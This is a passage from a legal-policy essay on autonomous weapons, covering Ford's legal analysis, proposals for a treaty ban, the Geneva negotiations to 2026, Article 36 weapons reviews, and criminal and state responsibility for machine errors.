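
Ford argues that whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law is "fundamentally the wrong question", because the weapons differ so much that nobody can answer it in advance. Lawyers can only assess a particular weapon for a particular use.

This is a good answer to the claim that existing law already forbids the whole class, but a weaker one to calls for a new prohibition, because states can ban a weapon even if some uses of it would be lawful. A mine in a fenced and empty field may threaten no civilian, yet most states have banned anti-personnel mines because armies do not reliably use them that way. States considering a treaty must judge whether a general rule would work better than leaving the decision to each army.

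In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch describes a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier may understand what is happening, but a machine may detect two armed people and a third running towards it. Ford would reply that nobody should send such a machine there. Human Rights Watch doubts that armies would show this restraint once they owned the weapons, and it wants a ban before they have invested too much to give them up. It also argues that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for a machine's unlawful acts.

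Much of the case for a ban rests on a prediction about how armies will behave, which a legal analysis cannot refute. Opponents such as Anderson and Waxman also make predictions. They expect armies to add autonomy in small steps, leaving no obvious point at which a ban should apply, and they warn that a ban could rule out weapons that would spare civilians. A ban would also be difficult to enforce, because an inspector could not tell from the outside of a drone whether its software waits for a person's approval.

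The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons and the duration, area and scale of their use, allow them only where civilians are absent, and require supervision by people who can intervene in time. Phalanx on the open sea could satisfy these rules, but the drone in the town could not.

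Ford's own test would exclude much of what the ICRC calls unpredictable, because a commander cannot be reasonably certain about such a weapon. Ford and the ICRC disagree mainly over attacks on people. If a weapon could reliably recognise enemy soldiers on a remote desert battlefield, Ford's reasoning would allow it to attack them, while the ICRC would forbid it. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, supports the ICRC. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Türk wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

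Some arguments for a ban, such as the one based on dignity, would stand even if every weapon passed Ford's test. Human Rights Watch and others hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person because it cannot understand the value of a life. That objection applies even to the soldier in the desert, however accurate the weapon. The usual reply is that killing someone with an artillery shell is no more respectful, and that sparing civilians matters more to human dignity than who or what makes the decision. But people decide where to fire the shell, so the comparison does not settle the matter. Ford writes about what the law requires and does not say whether it should protect dignity in this way.

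He also leaves out the effect of these weapons on how often wars happen, and he expressly sets aside the separate law on when states may resort to force. A General Assembly committee raised concerns about arms races, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups in a resolution it adopted in November 2025, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Two countries could each buy only weapons that Ford would consider lawful and still end up in an arms race. A treaty might prevent that, but only if the countries in the race joined it.

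### Geneva, 2016 to 2026

The main forum for such a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts land mines and blinding lasers. Ford and Chris Jenks, a law professor, attended its April 2016 talks and described them in *The International Discussion Continues* (Just Security, 2016). The main issues were the same as in 2014: definitions, human control, accountability and weapons reviews (the legal checks that states make before using a new weapon). The debate over definitions was mostly about whether to define autonomy at all. Most states embraced "meaningful human control" without defining it, but the final recommendation used the phrase "appropriate human involvement". Nearly every state that discussed weapons reviews called them critical. China questioned whether national reviews were enough, and India questioned their benefit.

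The meeting recommended that a formal group of government experts take over in 2017 and 2018. Ford and Jenks reported that a Russian representative had warned that Russia might withdraw its consent if the group did more than hold discussions. The convention works by consensus, so Russia's objection could stop the process.

Progress since then has been slow. In 2023 the member states asked the experts to formulate elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, began circulating a draft in 2024. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), in September 2025 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 did so a year later. Countries also made progress on the 2016 dispute over definitions. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous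 weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed in September on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons.

Support is broad in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions on such matters are not binding. Its first resolution on the subject passed in committee by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, with Russia and India among those against, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The full Assembly adopted another on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The most recent count, in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, is 163 in favour. Fewer countries support a treaty; the campaign puts the number at 130. The 2025 resolution affirms that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which Ford and his critics both accept.

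The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres called for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a message to the convention's review conference that November. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed opening negotiations.

Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting closely. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. One later draft called for the instrument mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only where necessary, which is close to Ford's position. At about two in the morning on the last day, the text still contained the words "negotiate"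 and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and both had been removed by 3:30.

The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit itself to binding rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Its members will again have to decide by consensus. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the conference, as others did for land mines. The United States and Russia never joined the mine ban. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, the existing rules that Ford describes would remain the main legal limits on their use of such weapons.

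## Testing and responsibility: the Harpy drone and a downed airliner

One existing rule applies before any fighting starts. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Ford relies heavily on these weapons reviews. Commanders can learn from them what a weapon can do, and after a disaster the reviews may help establish whether a commander committed a crime.

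Few states seem to conduct the reviews that Article 36 requires. More than 170 have joined the treaty, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than twenty countries known to conduct reviews. The United States is one of them, but it conducts reviews as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law.

### Unlawful in itself

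Under IHL, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or if it is inherently indiscriminate because nobody can aim it or control its effects. Ford thinks autonomy does not make a weapon unlawful on either ground. A bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer fires it, and software that selects targets does not in itself make a weapon strike at random.

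The point about wounds is hard to dispute, but the point about control depends on the machine. If nobody can foresee what a weapon will attack, as at Ford's level IV, it comes close to being a weapon whose effects nobody can control. In December 2025, the government experts who meet in Geneva provisionally agreed on a draft rule, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. The rule concerns unpredictability rather than autonomy, but it gives reviewers more to examine on the question of control than Ford expects.

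### Tanks among trees

Ford considers it harder to judge whether a weapon is lawful in its normal and expected use, especially if the weapon relies on machine learning. In the most common method, supervised learning, developers show an algorithm many labelled examples, such as millions of pictures of tanks, and it becomes more accurate as it adjusts itself.

Ford's first worry is wrong labels. If developers label a truck as a tank, the algorithm becomes worse at recognising both. His second worry is training data that does not match the battlefield. An algorithm trained only on tanks in woodland may learn that a tank is a tank-like object surrounded by trees, and fail to recognise one in the desert. Ford says the fault lies in the weapon's training, so the weapon is not malfunctioning.

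A weapon trained on pictures of tanks in woods may fail to recognize a tank in the desert, an error that harms no civilians. But it could also attack a forestry machine because the machine is large, has tracks and is standing among trees. Testers may overlook both errors if their own pictures come from the same woods. Ford proposes testing the weapon in surroundings that accurately reflect those in which an army will use it.

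Both of his worries concern accidents. Buchan adds the risk of deliberate deception, such as an enemy altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. He also warns that developers cannot always explain why a neural network acts as it does. A weapon may then pass its tests through "more luck than judgement", and nobody can be sure that it will work elsewhere.

### Harpy in the fog

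Ford illustrates the limits of testing with the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone. He supposes that it can tell military from civilian objects 98 per cent of the time in dry, sunny weather. That result is useful for those conditions, but it doesn't show how the drone performs at night or in rain or fog. Unlike a bullet, a weapon with sophisticated sensors may behave differently by day and by night.

The Harpy is an odd choice for this point because fog affects its radio receiver less than it would affect a camera. A civilian radar with an unfamiliar signal might be a better test. But the argument applies well to drones that recognise objects with cameras.

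Even in good weather, 98 per cent accuracy may be less reassuring than it sounds, for the same reason that so many of the alarms by the road were false. The illustrative table below, which does not come from Ford, is based on 100 radars, a drone that attacks every radar it classifies as military, and equal accuracy for military and civilian radars. The figure for fog is invented.

| Conditions | Military radars | Accuracy | Military radars attacked | Civilian radars attacked | Civilian share of attacks |
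|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and sunny | 10 | 98% | 9.8 | 1.8 | about 15% |
| Fog | 10 | 90% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Dry and sunny | 50 | 98% | 49 | 1 | 2% |

The commander needs to know the weapon's accuracy, which a reviewer can measure, and how many of the area's radars are military, which only someone who knows the area can estimate. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 2 per cent, testers need about 150 trials without a single error, with a separate set for each kind of weather.

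### Reviews since 2017

Ford makes five recommendations:

- Expertise: include technical experts in the review, or lawyers who understand the tests.
- Conditions: state the circumstances for which the reviewers have approved the weapon.
- Tasks: set out clearly what people will do and what the system will do.
- Timing: review the weapon before it moves from research to development, again before troops receive it, and periodically after that.
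- Learning: find out whether all copies of the weapon have had the same training and whether they go on learning in the field.

The advice on expertise and conditions has held up well. Buchan gives the example, much like Ford's Harpy, of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. It distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. He wants reviewers to give commanders a checklist of conditions. If experts cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, he wants reviewers to restrict it to predictable settings, require direct human control, or reject it.

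There is less agreement about when to repeat a review. Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole service life. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change, so a lighter drone that uses less fuel would not need one. The Geneva draft is closer to Buchan's view, since it would have states review modifications that significantly affect targeting or the weapon's expected effects. Ford's periodic reviews are better suited to a weapon that learns in the field, because without regular checks nobody may notice that it has changed. The draft would also have states prevent the weapon from significantly altering its own mission parameters without human intervention.

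Ford's periodic reviews depend on developers, reviewers and users sharing information with one another. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja describe in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) how difficult this has become. Companies update AI systems repeatedly, so buying one is more like buying a service than a gun. The companies may also hold most of the performance data, and contracts or trade secrecy can prevent reviewers from seeing it.

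Governments have begun to compare how they conduct legal reviews of weapons. Australia convened a third expert meeting in Geneva in March 2025, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the national practices officials presented there. The Geneva draft says only that states "should" conduct reviews. Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected that Article 36 already legally requires them, and wanted the draft's other requirements to be legally binding too.

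### From January to April

Ford's main example for discussing responsibility involves an autonomous weapon designed to attack enemy aircraft. Someone switches it on in January, and in April it attacks a civilian airliner. Ford compares this with an operator who launches a surface-to-air missile that destroys an unmistakably civilian aircraft ten seconds later. The possible crime in both cases is wilful killing, which requires that the accused caused a death and knew of the victim's protected status.

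The missile operator plainly caused the deaths, but Ford is less sure about the person who switched on the autonomous weapon. If its programmers had set it to shoot down the first airliner it detected, that person caused the deaths. If it selected the airliner from among many aircraft, Ford says the answer depends on how accurately the weapon could distinguish military from civilian aircraft, if at all, whether the commander understood its limits, and whether anyone had tested it in the same environment.

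These are good questions, but most concern fault rather than causation. The three-month delay doesn't settle causation either, since someone who sets a time bomb in January causes the deaths when it explodes in April. The best argument against causation is that the weapon itself selected the airliner, but it did so by running software a person had deliberately activated. A court could reasonably find that the activation caused the deaths and then ask whether the person was to blame.

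Blame is the harder issue. The missile operator could see what the target was, or at least had a particular target to check. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Ford accepts that a commander may know nothing about the victims until after the attack, and that the machine has no awareness. He therefore looks for gross or "culpable" negligence, a standard he takes from a textbook by the Italian judge Antonio Cassese. It requires conduct "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards", so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

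Test results then become evidence of what the commander knew. If testers reported that the weapon confuses airliners with bombers, and the commander still switches it on beneath a busy air route, that looks like gross negligence. If thorough tests over similar routes found no such problem, the commander has probably committed no crime. The case is harder if the commander never asked whether anyone had tested the weapon near civilian traffic.

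The commander may also get new evidence after January, for example if the weapon tracks an airliner as a target in February but does not fire. Ford says that reasonable measures may include monitoring the weapon and dealing with malfunctions. A prosecutor might therefore focus on the decision to leave the weapon on in March.

### Is gross negligence enough?

Ford's gross negligence standard would probably fail at the International Criminal Court. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's appeals judges interpreted that phrase as virtual certainty in the 2014 case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Ford does not discuss Article 30. He observes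 that the Rome Statute seems to demand greater culpability for some crimes, with wilful killing as his first example, but then applies gross negligence to the airliner, where the charge is wilful killing.

A long deployment could satisfy even the stricter test. Suppose the commander knows that the weapon mistakes 2 per cent of airliners for enemy aircraft, and expects 200 airliners to pass before April. If the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one is about 98 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was virtually certain of a disaster, although no particular flight was likely to be hit. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Accepting that risk to a planeload of passengers might still be grossly negligent, but it would not meet the Article 30 test.

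Other courts may be less strict. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the *Galić* case that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. An American court-martial can also convict a soldier of involuntary manslaughter through culpable negligence, which is close to Ford's standard. So his account describes what some courts could do better than it describes international criminal law in general.

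Ford's treatment of co-perpetrators has the same weakness. He argues that commanders and planners who together deploy a weapon, knowing that it cannot distinguish civilians in that environment, may share liability for the resulting war crime. He relies on a 2007 decision in Lubanga's case, under which it was enough to be aware of a risk and accept it. Judges at the same court rejected that test in 2009 in Jean-Pierre Bemba's case. Planners could still be liable if they knew that civilian deaths were virtually certain, but probably not if they merely accepted a risk.

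### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Command responsibility seems to offer an easier route, because it does not require the commander to have intended the crime. In the *Čelebići* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal set out three requirements. The commander must have effective control over subordinates who commit crimes, know or have reason to know about the crimes, and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute has its own "should have known" standard for military commanders, which is an exception to Article 30.

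The tribunal said that a commander has reason to know if reports show that some soldiers are violent or had been drinking before a mission. Ford compares such reports with a report that a weapon cannot reliably distinguish civilians. The tribunal held in *Blaškić* that awareness of a slight risk is not enough to meet the knowledge requirement.

But Ford wavers on whether the weapon can be a subordinate. He first cites a dictionary definition under which a subordinate can be a thing, and then cases in which prosecutors did not have to name the soldiers in a unit who committed the crimes. Two pages later he writes that a machine "is not a subordinate" within the meaning of the Geneva Conventions or their protocols. The later statement is more convincing, because the unnamed soldiers in those cases were people who could form criminal intent and be punished. A machine can do neither, so there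 is no subordinate's crime for which the commander could answer.

Ford also concedes that a sufficiently autonomous system may not obey, and that this would "sever" the relationship that command responsibility requires. This result is perverse, because the case against a commander under this doctrine weakens as the weapon becomes less controllable. He replies that deploying such a weapon still raises questions of individual responsibility. That is true, but the prosecutor would then have to prove the commander's own state of mind and would again face the problem of Article 30.

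The doctrine works better when prosecutors apply it to the people who operate and oversee the weapon. If an operator knowingly uses the weapon against civilians and a superior ignores reports of it, the superior may be liable under the ordinary rules. This covers deliberate misuse but does little to assign responsibility when the weapon hits an airliner that nobody meant to attack.

### Developers and states

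War crimes require an armed conflict, and engineers often finish their work before one begins. Ford imagines an engineer who designs a weapon in peacetime to commit war crimes, which it later does. The lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack found no international conviction for a war crime based on acts before the conflict started. This obstacle matters less if companies keep updating weapons during a war, as Goussac and Liivoja's account of AI procurement suggests they may, because an engineer who sends out an update then is acting during the conflict. But if the update was faulty, a prosecutor would still have to prove the engineer's knowledge or intent, and an honest programming mistake would not suffice.

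A state is responsible when conduct that the law attributes to it breaches an international obligation, whether or not anyone had criminal intent. Ford suggests treating an autonomous weapon as an "entity" that the state has empowered to exercise governmental authority. A simpler argument is that the armed forces are an organ of the state, and one of their members switched the weapon on. Ford notes that a state remains responsible even if its agents exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so he would also hold it responsible for a weapon's unanticipated acts.

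State responsibility still requires a breach. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the weapon made an error that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, the state may argue that it complied with IHL. Even when there is a breach, the injured state may have trouble finding a court with jurisdiction.

In 1988, for example, the *USS Vincennes*, an American cruiser equipped with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. No member of the crew faced criminal charges, although people had decided to fire.

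### The accountability gap

Critics say that autonomous weapons create an "accountability gap", in which a weapon does something that would be a crime if a soldier did it, but nobody is criminally responsible. Brown (2017) summarises Bonnie Docherty's argument. Docherty, of Human Rights Watch, calls the obstacles to accountability "monumental" and says that a main purpose of holding individuals accountable is to deter harmful behaviour. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) adds that the technical design and licensing of AI systems and the role of private developers create new difficulties.

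Ford's account closes part of the responsibility gap. A commander who knows that a weapon will kill civilians cannot escape responsibility by blaming the machine, and a state may owe compensation even when no individual is guilty. Some accidents involving other weapons also produce no conviction, as Flight 655 shows. Criminal law normally does not punish people who took proper care.

The remaining gap covers people who are careless but don't know that harm will follow. Suppose a company trained the weapon on too few airliners, the reviewer accepted the company's data, and the commander didn't read the whole report. Each was careless, but perhaps none was grossly negligent, and none knew that the weapon would attack an airliner. Under Article 30, a commander can even benefit from ignorance, because one who has seen no test results is less likely to know that a disaster is coming. A duty to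 test makes that excuse less acceptable, but a commander who breaches the duty may still lack the knowledge that Article 30 requires.

The Geneva draft says that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It requires states to ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command, and to investigate incidents. It does not create a new crime of reckless deployment, which would address the commander's responsibility more directly.

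Buchan concentrates on prevention, seeing a review as a way for states to avoid breaking the law and for members of their forces to avoid individual responsibility. If the review forbids use near civilian air routes, a commander who ignores it will find it hard to plead ignorance. A review that permits such use helps the commander's defence and shifts attention to the reviewers. But states usually keep their reviews secret, so the passengers' families might never learn whether the review permitted or forbade the use.
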